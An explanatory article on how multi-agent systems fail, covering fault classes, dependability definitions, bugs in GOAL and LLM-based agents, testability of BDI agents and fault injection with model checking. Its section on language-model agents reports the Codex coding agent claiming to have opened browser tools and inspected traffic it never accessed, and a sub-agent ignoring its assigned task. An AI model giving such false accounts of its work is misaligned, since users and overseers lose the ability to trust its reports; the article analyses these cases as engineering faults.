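# Faults in multi-agent systems: program bugs, unforeseen states, processor faults, communication faults and emergent behaviour

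## What counts as a fault, and the five classes

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that work together by exchanging messages. Each agent perceives part of its surroundings, decides what to do and does it without a person dictating the steps. Wagner (2000), in *Liberal Order for Software Agents*, also requires an agent to persist over time, reason and communicate. Communication causes trouble because it makes each agent's results depend on other agents. A calendar program that serves one person can fail only through its own faults, but once it bargains with a hundred other calendar programs, it can also fail because of theirs.

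Briot, Guessoum and colleagues wrote *Dynamic Adaptation of Replication Strategies for Reliable Agents* (2002) with intensive-care monitoring, air traffic control and process control in mind, where software has to run without interruption. Many newer agents run on large language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Cemri and Pan (2025) attribute the interest in these agents to their ability to carry out multi-step tasks while dealing with varied surroundings. Their paper opens by adapting Tolstoy's line about families to say that successful systems all work alike, while each failing system has its own problems.

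In a 2002 paper on keeping spare copies of agents, Alan Fedoruk and Ralph Deters sorted failures in multi-agent systems into five classes: program bugs, unforeseen states, processor faults, communication faults and unwanted emergent behaviour. Such classes let engineers count how often each kind of failure occurs and look for a way to prevent or detect every failure of that kind at once. Whether five classes are enough depends partly on what counts as a fault, a word that engineers use more narrowly than most people do.

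### The meeting scheduler

An example makes the narrow use easier to follow, and Briot and colleagues supply a good one. Each person in an organisation has an assistant agent that keeps that person's calendar. Someone who wants a meeting gives the assistant a title, a description, some possible dates, the participants and a priority. The assistant then becomes the initiator of a negotiation with the participants' assistants, which follows a standard pattern for agents, the contract net protocol:

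1. The initiator's agent sends the participants' agents a call for proposals.
2. Each of them answers with a time it can offer, or refuses.
3. The initiator's agent accepts or rejects each offer.
4. The agents that agreed to the meeting confirm that they have scheduled it.

New negotiations start while others are still running, and Briot and colleagues imagine more than 100 assistants negotiating at once. No central component checks that the calendars agree in the end.

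### From fault to failure

The usual definitions of failure, error and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A system delivers a service to its users, who may be people or other systems. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong value in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The wording is cautious because somebody has to decide where to stop tracing causes backwards, whether at the wrong line of code, the programmer who wrote it or the manager who cut the review.

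Suppose the agent that arranges Ines's meetings has a defect in its code for the autumn clock change, so that it reads every appointment after the change as an hour later than it is. This defect is the fault. In June a colleague's agent calls for proposals for a meeting one morning in November, when Ines has a dentist's appointment at ten. Her agent places the appointment at eleven and marks ten o'clock as free. This wrong entry is the error. Her agent fails when it offers ten o'clock, because the error has then reached another agent as false information.

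The initiator's agent has no defect. The false offer is a fault from outside that produces a new error in the agent, a record that ten o'clock suits everybody, and the agent books the meeting. When Ines finds the clash in November, the scheduler as a whole has failed. The false offer was a failure of the agent that sent it and a fault for the agent that received it, depending on where one draws the boundary. Avižienis and colleagues build this into their scheme by treating each component as a system in its own right.

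The chain often stops before a failure. If another participant had refused ten o'clock, the meeting would have moved to a different hour and the false offer would have done no harm. If Ines had cancelled the dentist, the wrong entry would have been deleted with the appointment. According to Avižienis and colleagues, two things decide whether an error becomes a failure. One is the system's structure, above all its redundancy, which may be deliberate or accidental. The other is what the system does next, since it may never need the wrong value or may overwrite it before using it.

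Sources differ on how broadly they define "failure". In *Towards Reliable Multi-Agent Systems*, a later chapter from the same Paris group, Guessoum, Briot and colleagues write that faults result in output errors, which can lead a component to deviate from its specified behaviour. The glossary of *Advances in Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Systems* also defines failure relative to the specification. It cites the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues, but their definition is wider. They judge the service by what the system is for, and they allow that the written specification may itself be wrong. A service can comply with the specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who have then uncovered a specification fault. Such failures may be open to dispute, and people may recognise them only by their consequences.

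The wide reading seems better for multi-agent systems. If every assistant in an office follows its specification and the office still cannot arrange a meeting, it is hard to say on the narrow reading that anything has failed. On the wide reading, the scheduler has clearly failed, because its function was to arrange meetings.

### Why a fault can lie dormant

The defect in Ines's assistant did no harm until somebody asked about a date after the clock change. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. They call the input that activates a dormant fault the activation pattern. Most internal faults alternate between the two states. After the call about November, for example, the same agent handles a call about July correctly.

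Testing gives only limited assurance because faults can lie dormant. If a tester never applies the activation pattern, the program appears to work and nothing else reveals the fault. *Types of faults*, a set of lecture slides on the 2004 definitions, repeats the old maxim that testing can check for the presence of faults but not their absence. Some faults are easy to reproduce once someone knows the trigger. Others depend on a rare combination of the program's internal state and the requests it receives, and these can be very hard to reproduce. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the design and coding faults that remain in large, complex software are of this second kind. Agents seem prone to them because they receive requests from many other programs in no fixed order.

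The slides' example of a fault that stayed dormant at first is the maiden launch of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The engineers had reused Ariane 4's software for the inertial system, which tracks the rocket's motion. On Ariane 5, the software received numbers larger than it could handle and overflowed. Nobody had tested this case, for lack of budget. The inertial system then output diagnostic patterns, meant as failure messages, and the control system processed them as flight data and acted on them. A backup inertial system had failed some milliseconds earlier. The rocket veered off course and began to break up 37 seconds after lift-off, and the range safety mechanism blew it up.

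As with the scheduler, the failure was a chain, in which an overflow in one component led to a wrong command in the next. The accident is also hard to classify. The account that the slides quote calls the cause a software "bug", but it could equally be described as old code meeting a situation its designers had not provided for, which would put the accident under unforeseen states.

### The five classes

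Briot and colleagues report the list of Fedoruk and Deters as five names, without definitions. The names are clear enough to apply to the scheduler, one way of breaking it for each:

- A program bug is code that does not do what its design says: an assistant checks when appointments start but not when they end, and offers an hour in the middle of a long one.
- An unforeseen state is a situation that the designers did not provide for and the tests did not reach: two initiators accept the same offered hour within a second of each other, and the assistant has no rule for choosing between them.
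- A processor fault is a crash of the machine or process that runs an agent, or a shortage of its resources: the initiator's machine goes down after the offers have come in, and the other agents go on holding hours for a meeting that nobody is arranging any more.
- A communication fault is a broken link, or a message that the network loses, delays, duplicates, reorders or corrupts: one confirmation never arrives, and the initiator's agent treats as undecided a person who already has the meeting in her calendar.
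- Unwanted emergent behaviour is harm that arises from interaction although each agent works as designed: every assistant moves less important meetings to make room for more important ones, and one urgent request sets off a wave of rescheduling across the office.

Only the crash is close to what Briot and colleagues describe, which is that losing one important participant's assistant may disorganise the whole process. The other four cases are illustrations.

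Other writers on agents drew up similar lists. Kumar, Cohen and Levesque name bugs, badly handled exceptions (unusual conditions that interrupt a program's normal course), machine crashes and networks that split into parts with no contact. *A Predictive Method for Providing Fault Tolerance in Multi agent Systems* lists software bugs, system crashes, shortage of resources, and slow or failed links. Both present these as faults that agents share with any distributed system, one whose parts run on several machines. Both lists include bugs, crashes and communication faults. The badly handled exceptions in the first list are close to unforeseen states. Neither list includes emergent behaviour, although Kumar and colleagues leave theirs open-ended.

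Much of the five-class list therefore applies to ordinary distributed systems too, but agents make a fault harder to deal with once it occurs. *Using dynamic proxy agent replicate groups to improve fault-tolerance in multi-agent systems* (2003) gives two reasons. The systems have no central control, so it is hard to detect and treat the failure of a single agent, and the agents are social, so a fault may spread from one to another. The paper lists this brittleness among the reasons why so few of the systems that researchers had developed were in use.

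The list doesn't quite fit the 2004 definitions, which came two years later. A program bug is a fault in the strict sense. An unforeseen state is a circumstance, and the fault would be the gap in the design that it exposes. Unwanted emergent behaviour is something an outside observer sees the system do, so it looks more like a failure than the cause of one. A crash is a failure of the machine and a fault for the agent that was running on it. Briot and colleagues also switch from "faults" to "failures" within a few lines when they introduce the classes.

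This probably doesn't matter much for day-to-day engineering, but it does mean that one incident can belong to two classes. If a duplicated message starts the wave of rescheduling, the incident is a communication fault when classified by cause, but emergent behaviour when classified by what the office saw.

### Where the list comes from

Two years before Fedoruk and Deters, Wagner had published another list of five. His article is an economic analysis of social order among software agents. Software had moved from the laboratory into firms and households, where unpredictable programs could do harm, and he compared their situation to the one in which Thomas Hobbes expected a war of each against all. Wagner presents his five problems through a process of elimination.

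A program with a bug contains errors and does not behave as designed. With a design bug, the code is free of errors but the design is wrong. A virus has neither defect, but it manipulates other people's data or programs and can do damage on purpose. What Wagner calls a devil leaves other programs unchanged but steals, manipulates or distributes data, knowing full well what the data mean, in order to do damage. In the last class, the emergent problem, the programs are sound and violate nobody's rights, but the combined effect of many of them is harmful and unintended.

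Both lists start with code that departs from its design and end with harm that no single program contains, but they differ a good deal in between. Wagner's design bug overlaps with the unforeseen state, since a design that leaves out a situation is in one sense mistaken, but a design can also be wrong about situations its designers foresaw. Wagner's list omits crashed machines and lost messages, while Fedoruk and Deters leave out the virus, the devil and every other kind of malice.

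Fedoruk and Deters knew Wagner's article, because they cite it in a companion paper of the same year. They could have taken bugs and emergence from it and replaced the malicious programs with hardware and networks. But the citation is limited evidence of this, since it does not show what they used the article for, and almost anyone listing faults would put bugs first.

Briot and colleagues discuss the five classes but apply their own method to only two, processor faults and communication faults. The method protects important agents with replicas, copies that take over when the original is lost. They give two reasons for leaving out the other three classes. First, an adaptive agent changes its behaviour as it runs, so its unwanted states are hard to define, and a rule for identifying them might soon be out of date. Second, a multi-agent system has no global control, so an external observer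 can detect unwanted emergent behaviour, but the system cannot easily do so automatically from within. In the scheduler, for example, each assistant in the wave of rescheduling sees only that it has many reasonable requests that morning.

These reasons explain fairly well why unforeseen states and emergent behaviour were left out, but not why program bugs were. Briot and colleagues offer no separate argument for omitting bugs, but Avižienis and colleagues supply one. Identical copies help against hardware that breaks down independently, but not against a bug that the same input reliably triggers, because every copy contains it. Only separately designed versions get round such a bug. Briot and colleagues nevertheless thought that their approach could extend to the other classes. In the later chapter, Guessoum and colleagues narrowed the target further to crash failures, in which a component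 stops producing output, and which they call the simplest kind to deal with.

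## Program bugs

The clock-change defect in Ines's assistant was the kind of calculation error that any calendar program could contain. Many agent programs, however, contain little calculation. Their programmers write rules for when to do what, and the agent chooses among the rules according to its beliefs and goals. A bug can be in an action or in the condition for taking it. If the condition is wrong, the agent may take a correct action at the wrong time.

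GOAL, a programming language for agents, works this way. As Winikoff (2014), in *Novice Programmers’ Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs*, describes it, a GOAL agent keeps a set of beliefs (statements it treats as true) and a set of goals (statements it tries to make true). Its rules have the form "if condition then actions", and the conditions refer to the beliefs and goals. An action can change the agent's surroundings, insert or delete a belief, adopt or drop a goal, or send a message. The agent runs through the same cycle again and again:

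1. It discards the percepts, or reports from its surroundings, that it received in the previous cycle.
2. It receives new percepts and applies every percept rule whose condition holds, which brings its beliefs up to date.
3. It goes through its action rules in order and carries out the first one that it can.
4. It drops any goal that it now believes it has achieved.

### One weak condition, two failures

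The test problem in Winikoff's study is a small artificial world where an agent moves between rooms, picks up coloured blocks and delivers them to a drop zone in a fixed order. Suppose the order is red, then blue, and a programmer writes this rule: if the agent is at the drop zone and red is due next, insert the belief that red has arrived and adopt the goal of fetching a blue block.

The programmer assumed the agent would arrive holding the red block, but the condition doesn't mention the block. An agent that crosses the drop zone empty-handed on its way to another room also meets the condition. It then falsely believes that the red block has arrived and pursues the wrong goal by setting off to find a blue block. The condition is too weak, meaning that it holds when it should not. If a condition is too strong, the agent does nothing when it ought to act.

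Winikoff counts the false belief and the wrong goal as two failures caused by one fault, so he classifies faults and failures separately. His definition of "failure" is broader than the 2004 definition by Avižienis and colleagues. Under their definitions, the belief and the goal are errors because they are internal to the agent, and the agent fails only when it brings a blue block to a drop zone that still needs a red one. In a team, the agent could fail sooner if it reports its deliveries, because it would send the false belief to the other agents and none of them would look for the red block.

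### Why a rule can fire forever

In Jason, a comparable language, a rule that responds to a new goal runs when the goal appears and runs again only if something posts the goal again. GOAL's rules have no such trigger, so a rule of the form "if the agent has this goal, then do that" stays applicable as long as the agent has the goal. If neither the action nor a percept changes the agent's beliefs or goals, the agent starts the next cycle in the same state as the last, goes through the same rules in the same order, and picks the same one.

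In one of the student programs that Winikoff debugged, the agent fetched block 44 from a room, delivered it, returned to the room and then repeatedly tried to go to block 44. The program had a rule that made the agent adopt the goal of reaching a block if it was in a room, held nothing, and believed that the room contained a block of the next colour due. The agent had never deleted its belief about where block 44 was, and since the block no longer existed, trying to reach it changed nothing. With this rule, the loop can occur only when a colour that the agent has already delivered comes up again in the list of required colours, so a test whose list never repeats a colour would not reveal the fault.

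Winikoff repaired the bug by extending the condition to require that the block not be in the program's existing record of delivered blocks. He mentions another repair, deleting the belief about the block's position when the agent picks the block up. With the first repair, the fault is a condition that is too weak, while with the second it looks more like a missing action in a different part of the program. So the location of a bug depends partly on who repairs it, even in a student exercise of a couple of hundred lines.

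### Bugs in 36 student programs

Winikoff started with 55 programs that first-year students at Delft had written for an assignment. He excluded four that would not run and tested the others on more than 7,300 starting configurations, including every arrangement of blocks within a small limit. A program passed if it delivered all the required blocks in every run, even if it was slow or delivered extra ones. Ten passed and 41 failed. He excluded five of the failed programs, which needed more than ten changes each, because there were so many ways to repair them, and this left 36 faulty programs.

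He repaired each program with as few changes as he could, reran the tests and compared the two versions. He treated each difference as a fault. To identify the failure each fault would cause, he asked what would go wrong if it were the program's only fault, because the behaviour he observed could come from several faults together. He counted programs rather than individual faults, so a program with two weak conditions appears once under that type.

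His fault types follow the written structure of a GOAL program. He derived most of them from the language in advance and added others when he found them in the students' work.

| Fault | Programs (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Rules in the wrong order | 19 |
| Condition too weak | 15 |
| Two programmer-defined actions in one rule | 9 |
| Action missing from a rule | 8 |
| Condition too strong | 7 |
| Wrong definition of an action | 6 |
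| Missing rule | 5 |
| Condition wrong in some other way | 5 |
| Additional, wrong rule | 3 |
| Other | 3 |
| Wrong action in a rule | 2 |
| "If" where the rule needed "for all" | 2 |
| Typing mistake | 2 |
| Fault in background knowledge | 0 |
| Fault in initial beliefs or goals | 0 |

The failure types follow the cycle of execution: taking in percepts, managing goals and acting.

| Failure | Programs (of 36) |
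|---|---|
| Selects the wrong action | 29 |
| Does not deal with a percept | 12 |
| Processes a percept wrongly in some other way | 10 |
| Updates beliefs wrongly when it acts | 10 |
| Adopts a goal it should not adopt | 7 |
| Adopts a second goal of the same type | 7 |
| Does not adopt a goal it should adopt | 5 |
| Does not drop a goal it should drop | 4 |
| Acts when it should wait | 2 |
| Drops a goal it should keep | 1 |
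| Attempts an action that does not exist | 1 |

The two most common faults, wrong conditions and wrongly ordered rules, are closely related. Order matters only when several rules could apply at once, and tighter conditions would prevent that. Winikoff found that 31 of the 36 programs had at least one of these two faults, and 14 had no other kind. The students' programs mostly had the right actions but performed them at the wrong times. Winikoff suggests that a tool could compare the rules' conditions and warn the programmer wherever two overlap.

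The nine programs with two actions in one rule broke a restriction in GOAL, but the interpreter accepted them without reporting an error and tried to perform both actions in the same cycle. In other agent languages, the second action would start after the first finished, and the students probably expected the same here. Winikoff counts these as faults in the programs but also recommends changing the language.

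These counts may not carry over to other agents. The programmers were beginners, and Winikoff saw only their final submissions, from which they may already have removed the easy bugs. GOAL's reliance on rule order makes the most common fault easier to commit, so another language might give a different ranking. The most serious limit for multi-agent systems is that each program ran a single agent, so no fault could involve a message to another agent. Winikoff cites work by Pedersen and Jones on beginners' parallel programs, in which most faults lay in ordinary sequential code but the few that involved message passing were harder to debug. If multi-agent programs follow the same pattern, counts from single agents may be a fair guide to how many bugs a system has, but not to how long they take to fix.

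### Bugs in agents built on language models

A newer agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and the ordinary code around it, often called the harness. The harness sends the model its instructions, interprets its output, runs the tools the model calls and keeps track of the conversation. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied faults in open-source software of this kind in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They selected 40 Python projects on AI agents from the code-sharing site GitHub, each with more than 1,000 stars and at least 30 reported issues. They gathered closed issues and accepted code changes from these projects and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to discard items that did not concern bugs. They then analysed a sample of 385 of the remaining 13,602 items by hand.

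They sorted the sample into 34 fault types under four headings, which they call dimensions:

- System infrastructure and reliability (155 faults) covers missing or incompatible software packages, errors that the code suppresses, and faulty interfaces and documentation.
- Agent reasoning and control (86) covers wrong model settings, defects in how one agent delegates work to another, and agents that do not stop.
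- Context and memory (67) consists mostly of input that the code parses or checks wrongly.
- Tooling, integration and actuation (62) covers wrong calls to tools, broken connections to outside services and badly coordinated parallel work.

These numbers add up to 370, not 385, and the counts of root causes add up to 361, so the proportions are approximate. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch in data format, where one component passes data in a form the next does not accept. Dependency drift, where an outside library changes and breaks the code that relies on it, was second at 22%. Shah and colleagues attribute another 14% to difficulty keeping an agent's internal state consistent over a long run, and 12% to unstable interfaces with the models. In one case from AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, an update to OpenAI's client software removed support for a time-limit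 setting, and the agents' requests began to fail.

That last case only loosely counts as a program bug, because AutoGen's code worked as designed until someone else's software changed. Much of the largest dimension consists of similar cases, which don't clearly fit any of Fedoruk and Deters's five classes.

Faults specific to agents seem to be a minority. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks and classed 52% as general programming faults, such as unhandled cases, and 22% as specific to agents. In the sample of Shah and colleagues, reasoning and control account for 23% of the faults assigned a dimension. The two studies share some projects and define their categories differently, so the figures may be close partly by chance.

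Shah and colleagues also asked 145 practitioners to rate the relevance of each fault type from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.97, and 84% of respondents said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had encountered. This is decent evidence that the types are real, though it doesn't show how often each occurs. In comments on what was missing, some respondents wanted more on coordination between agents, the subject of Cemri and Pan's taxonomy, MAST. One wrote that many failures were cases where the model's output "looks correct but is logically wrong".

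Both studies relied largely on reports that had ended in a repair, which probably explains part of this gap. If a model gives a wrong answer and nobody can find code to change, the report is unlikely to end in a repair, so such answers are probably rarer in these samples than in practice.

### Whether a model's wrong answer is a bug

A fault in the harness is an ordinary program bug, even if only an unusual output from the model exposes it, because a programmer can find the line responsible and correct it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, collected 255 reports of failures that needed both a particular response from the model and a harness that handled it badly. In one, the model described a code change in valid text that contained backticks. The harness passed the text to the command line, which treats anything between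 backticks as a command, and part of the description was lost.

Some harness faults resemble that of the GOAL agent that kept going to block 44. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that tried to edit a file by replacing a passage that the file did not contain. The tool reported the mismatch, and the agent reread the file and attempted an edit with the same problem, repeating this until it reached a limit or the user stopped it. The state does change here, because each failed attempt lengthens the text that the model receives, but the model keeps producing much the same action. A program can easily detect exact repetition, but attempts that differ in wording and have the same effect are harder to detect.

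A prompt, the written instruction to the model, can also contain a bug. Zhang and colleagues report a manager agent that could not delegate work because its prompt called a parameter "request" when the code expected "task". The repair was to correct the wording. As with a misspelt variable, there was a correct name to check against.

In other cases, there is nothing comparable to correct. The coding agent Codex told a user that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. It had no access to those tools, and Chen and colleagues report that the harness had no record of any such calls. The statement came from a trained model, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical values that no programmer wrote individually.

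On a narrow reading, the false report is not a bug. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) repeats the standard definition of a bug as an incorrect step, process or data definition that a developer has put into the program. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) adds that a program fault cannot exist without a specification, although people often leave the specification implicit. In the case of the false report, no developer wrote a wrong step, and no document specified what the model should output in that situation. Zhang and colleagues likewise exclude from their count any "task-level failure", in which an agent misses its objective although the code works as intended. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), many experts would just as readily call misclassification and statistical error features of machine learning.

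The wide reading identifies bugs by behaviour. *Automatic Software Repair* (2018) defines a bug as a deviation between what a program did and what an observer expected of it. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) applies the same idea to learned components, so that any difference between their existing and their required behaviour is a bug. The user required a true report and got a false one, so this reading counts the failure as a bug. It does so even though no line of code is wrong, since *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) allows a bug to lie in the data.

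Both readings need a standard for judging the output, and it is hard to say what that standard is for a trained model. *Miscomputation in software* (2017) discusses this in a dialogue about Google Translate, which had rendered "Russia" as "Mordor". The program met its specification if that was to run a certain learning algorithm on text from the Ukrainian internet, but violated it if that was to translate accurately. The dialogue compares the instruction to translate accurately to a marketing slogan. The speakers also consider whether the training data are part of the program. If not, the data need their own specification.

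The narrow reading seems more useful for the five classes. A class of faults is worth having if the same treatment works for all its members, and it does for bugs in code. Someone finds the line, changes it and runs the test again, and until then every identical copy of the agent repeats the bug. A model's output can vary between runs on the same prompt, so one correct answer does not confirm a repair. However, the narrow reading leaves the false report without a class. The report is still a failure by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because the user did not get the service that the agent is for.

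Who is expected to fix a fault often depends on how the fault is labelled. When Codex overwrote a user's own changes to a file, the user proposed that the harness check the file's version before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". Such open disagreement appeared in only 19 of the 255 reports that Chen and colleagues read. Far more often, the developers took no clear position.

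In another Codex report, a main agent started a sub-agent and gave it a copy of the whole conversation, then a message telling it to treat the next instruction as its own task. The sub-agent's model disregarded that message, carried on as if it were the main agent and tried to start sub-agents itself. One could blame the model for not following the instruction, or the harness for copying a conversation that made the confusion likely.

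Developers' repairs to the harness follow the narrow reading fairly closely. Chen and colleagues found that developers had accepted a change to the harness in 22 of the 62 cases where the model gave a tool unexpected values, and in 18 of the 49 where its output did not fit the required format. Both kinds of output break a rule that code can check. Developers had accepted a change in 1 of 20 cases where the model had made up a fact.

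## Unforeseen states

A programmer can repair a bug by comparing what the code does with what the design requires. This doesn't work for an unforeseen state, because the designers never decided what the agent should do in it. The system can therefore fail its users even when the code fully matches its specification.

### A withdrawal in mid-negotiation

Suppose Ben's assistant in the meeting scheduler has offered Tuesday at ten and the initiator's agent has accepted. Before the assistant confirms, Ben tells it he has to be in another city on Tuesday.

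The scheduler's negotiation has no message for withdrawing an offer after acceptance. What happens next depends on how somebody happened to write the code:

- The assistant may book the meeting on top of the trip and confirm it, since a confirmation is what normally follows an acceptance. The others then turn up to a meeting without Ben.
- It may send nothing. The initiator's agent goes on waiting, and the other assistants keep Tuesday at ten blocked.
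- It may send a refusal, the closest message it has. The initiator's agent expects refusals only in reply to a call, so it may discard this one.

A tester who works from the design is unlikely to find any of this. Tests based on the design cover offers, refusals, acceptances, rejections and confirmations, and the assistant passes them all. Even a tester who happened to try the withdrawal would have no expected result to compare with the assistant's behaviour.

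The designers could add a withdrawal message, but this would create new states that also need rules. For example, the withdrawal might reach the initiator's agent after it has told everybody that the meeting is fixed, or two participants might withdraw at once.

Whether the missing rule counts as a bug depends on how much the design covers. If the design required all calendars to agree at the end of a negotiation, the double booking would violate it, and the missing rule would be a bug. Winikoff could count missing rules as faults in the student programs because the assignment stated the task. A general requirement like this would show that something had gone wrong with Ben's meeting, but somebody would still have to decide whether to hold the meeting without him or move it. This seems to me the best practical reason for keeping the two classes apart.

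### How interaction multiplies states

Ben's change of plan and the acceptance are both ordinary events, and the designers had probably thought about each. They missed the case where one event falls between two others, and there are a great many such combinations.

If an agent can be in ten states, ten such agents have 10¹⁰ joint states, and each additional agent multiplies that number by ten. A test program that checked a thousand joint states a second would need almost four months to check them all for ten agents. Some combinations can never occur, but working out which ones is a large job.

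The order of events adds more possibilities. If two agents take ten steps each, their combined run has twenty steps, and choosing which ten belong to the first agent fixes the order. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) gives the general formula for two runs of *l* steps, (2*l*)!/(*l*! × *l*!), which is 184,756 for *l* = 10. A third agent taking ten steps raises the number of orders to 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.6 trillion.

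These figures overstate the work somewhat. If two assistants each update their own calendar, the order makes no difference, and an agent waiting for a reply can't take its next step until the reply comes. But the order matters when two initiators want the same hour, and testers don't always know in advance which steps affect each other.

The environment also multiplies the number of possible states, even for a single agent. When Winikoff tested the students' block-delivery programs, each block could have one of three colours and start in one of three rooms, so each extra block multiplied the number of starting configurations by nine, from 729 with three blocks to 6,561 with four.

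### How many tests one agent needs

Winikoff and Cranefield asked whether testing could ever give adequate assurance for a single agent. They studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose plans from a library based on their current beliefs. Each plan has a goal, a condition under which it applies and a list of steps. In their example, an agent that wants to get home can take the train if one is about to leave, cycle if it has a bicycle and there is no rain, or take the bus in any circumstances. If the trains turn out to be delayed, the agent tries another plan, and it gives up only when no untried plan applies.

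Retrying with another plan after one fails, called failure handling, greatly increases the number of possible runs. If a goal has three plans of one action each, an agent without failure handling can succeed in three ways, one for each plan. With failure handling, it can also succeed after one failed plan, in six ways if the order counts, or after two failed plans, in another six, for a total of 15. If a larger plan needs two such goals in succession, the numbers multiply, giving 225 successful runs instead of nine.

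Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the number of runs for regular trees, in which every goal has the same number of plans and every plan above the lowest level has the same number of subgoals. Their standard for adequate testing, "all paths", requires a test for every possible route through the program. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, applied the weaker "all edges" standard to the same trees. It requires only that the tests together take every branch at least once.

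| Goals | Plans per goal | Actions | Successful paths without failure handling | Successful paths with failure handling | Tests for all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 141 |
| 91 | 3 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 259 | 2 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 157 | 3 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 |

Testing a whole agent to the first standard is infeasible, but a patient team could test one to the second in about a week, or perhaps in an afternoon if the tests run automatically.

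The results differ so much because all-paths testing covers every combination of earlier and later choices. Suppose the agent also has to get to work in the morning, again by bicycle, train or bus. Ignoring failures, a day then has nine possible combinations, but three test runs take every branch if the agent travels both ways by bicycle in one, by train in another and by bus in the third. The agent passes all three. It fails when it goes to work by train and chooses the bicycle for the way back, because the bicycle is at home. With ten such choices in a row, there would be 59,049 combinations, but three runs could still take every branch.

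An agent's earlier actions often change what its later ones can achieve, as in the bicycle example. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) mentions this as an argument for testing all paths, and notes that covering all edges is regarded as a minimum even for traditional software. The smaller test counts for all edges therefore don't refute the larger ones for all paths. An adequate set of tests lies somewhere between the two, but the gap is enormous.

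Winikoff presents the later analysis as support for the earlier conclusion that BDI agents are harder to test than ordinary programs of the same size, so it would also be an exaggeration to call this a dispute. The support is fairly modest. An ordinary program of 62 statements has at most about 7 billion paths, while the smallest agent in the table has more than 6 trillion successful paths. Under the all-edges criterion, the same program needs at most 62 tests, or 122 if one statement handles exceptions, while the agent needs 141. The comparison reverses for the agent with 776 actions, which needs 1,585 tests, while an ordinary program of that size with a realistic share of exception handling can need 6,940.

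No real program resembles the regular trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a workflow system from Daimler with 57 goals. It had 294,912 successful paths without failure handling and between 9.66 × 10¹¹ and 2.98 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on whether each of the lowest plans contains one action or four. That is fewer than the regular trees of similar size would suggest, but still far too many to test. Limiting the number of failures doesn't make testing feasible either. For the tree with 91 goals, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remain even if at most a tenth of the actions in any run fail.

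Failure handling makes agents more reliable. In the same tree, if each action independently fails 5% of the time, the agent misses its main goal in 72% of runs without failure handling and in 0.81% with it. But the remaining failures are hard to find, because random tests will seldom trigger them.

Both standards have a more basic limitation for unforeseen states, because they count only routes through existing code. If nobody wrote a rule for withdrawals, the tests have no branch to take, and a tester can reach full coverage without learning of the gap. Full coverage can also miss a dormant bug, such as the clock-change defect in Ines's assistant, because the same path can run with different values and the tests may not include those that trigger the bug.

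Coverage also can't show whether the behaviour along a path is acceptable. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic-control agent that turns every light at a junction green. This achieves the agent's goal, so only a requirement about safe junctions would reveal the problem.

### Checking every state of a model

Model checking replaces test runs with an exhaustive search. An engineer describes each agent by a finite set of states, the actions it may take in each state, and how those actions change its state. A model checker then explores every joint state that the agents can reach and determines whether a stated property holds in all of them. This suits cases like Ben's, where each event is familiar and only the combination is new, because nobody has to think of the combination as long as the model contains the events.

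*Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance* (Ezekiel and Lomuscio, 2009) uses both techniques to examine what happens after a fault occurs inside an agent. Its example is a protocol in which a sender has to get one bit to a receiver across a channel that may drop messages in either direction. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until the bit arrives and then sends acknowledgements continuously.

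The property to verify is that whenever the sender has received an acknowledgement, it knows that the receiver knows the bit. Here, an agent "knows" a fact exactly when the fact is true in every reachable joint state that looks the same to that agent as the current one. The model checker MCMAS confirmed the property for the correct model.

Ezekiel and Lomuscio then wrote a compiler that turns a correct model into a faulty one. It makes three changes:

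1. It adds a new agent, the fault injector. In some runs the injector never acts. In the others it is free at every step to inject a fault or leave the system alone.
2. It alters the rules for one variable in one agent. The original rules apply while the injector does nothing. When the injector acts, the variable flips to its opposite, sticks at its current value or takes a random value, depending on the type of fault that the engineer has chosen.
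3. It adds labels to the model, so that a property can refer to runs without faults or to moments when a fault is occurring.

For the sender and receiver, they chose to flip the receiver's record of whether the bit had arrived. The receiver could now acknowledge a bit that it had never received. They checked the original property again, together with several variants:

| Property checked in the faulty model | Result |
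|---|---|
| The original property always holds | False |
| It holds in runs where no fault ever occurs | True |
| It holds at every moment when no fault is occurring | False |
| It holds permanently from the first fault onwards | False |
| After a fault, it can hold at some later point | False |
| After a fault, it is certain to hold at some later point | False |

The second result is a check that the compiler has not damaged the correct behaviour. The third shows that the harm continues after the fault ends. The receiver's record may be wrong for only one step, but by then the sender has its acknowledgement and keeps it. The last two results mean that the protocol can't be relied on to recover, because the sender stops sending after an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement was false, the bit may never arrive.

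The protocol repeats the bit to handle lost messages, but it does not handle a receiver that is wrong about its own state. The injected fault leads the agents into this situation. Ezekiel and Lomuscio had to choose the variable and the type of fault, but did not have to work out the consequences by hand.

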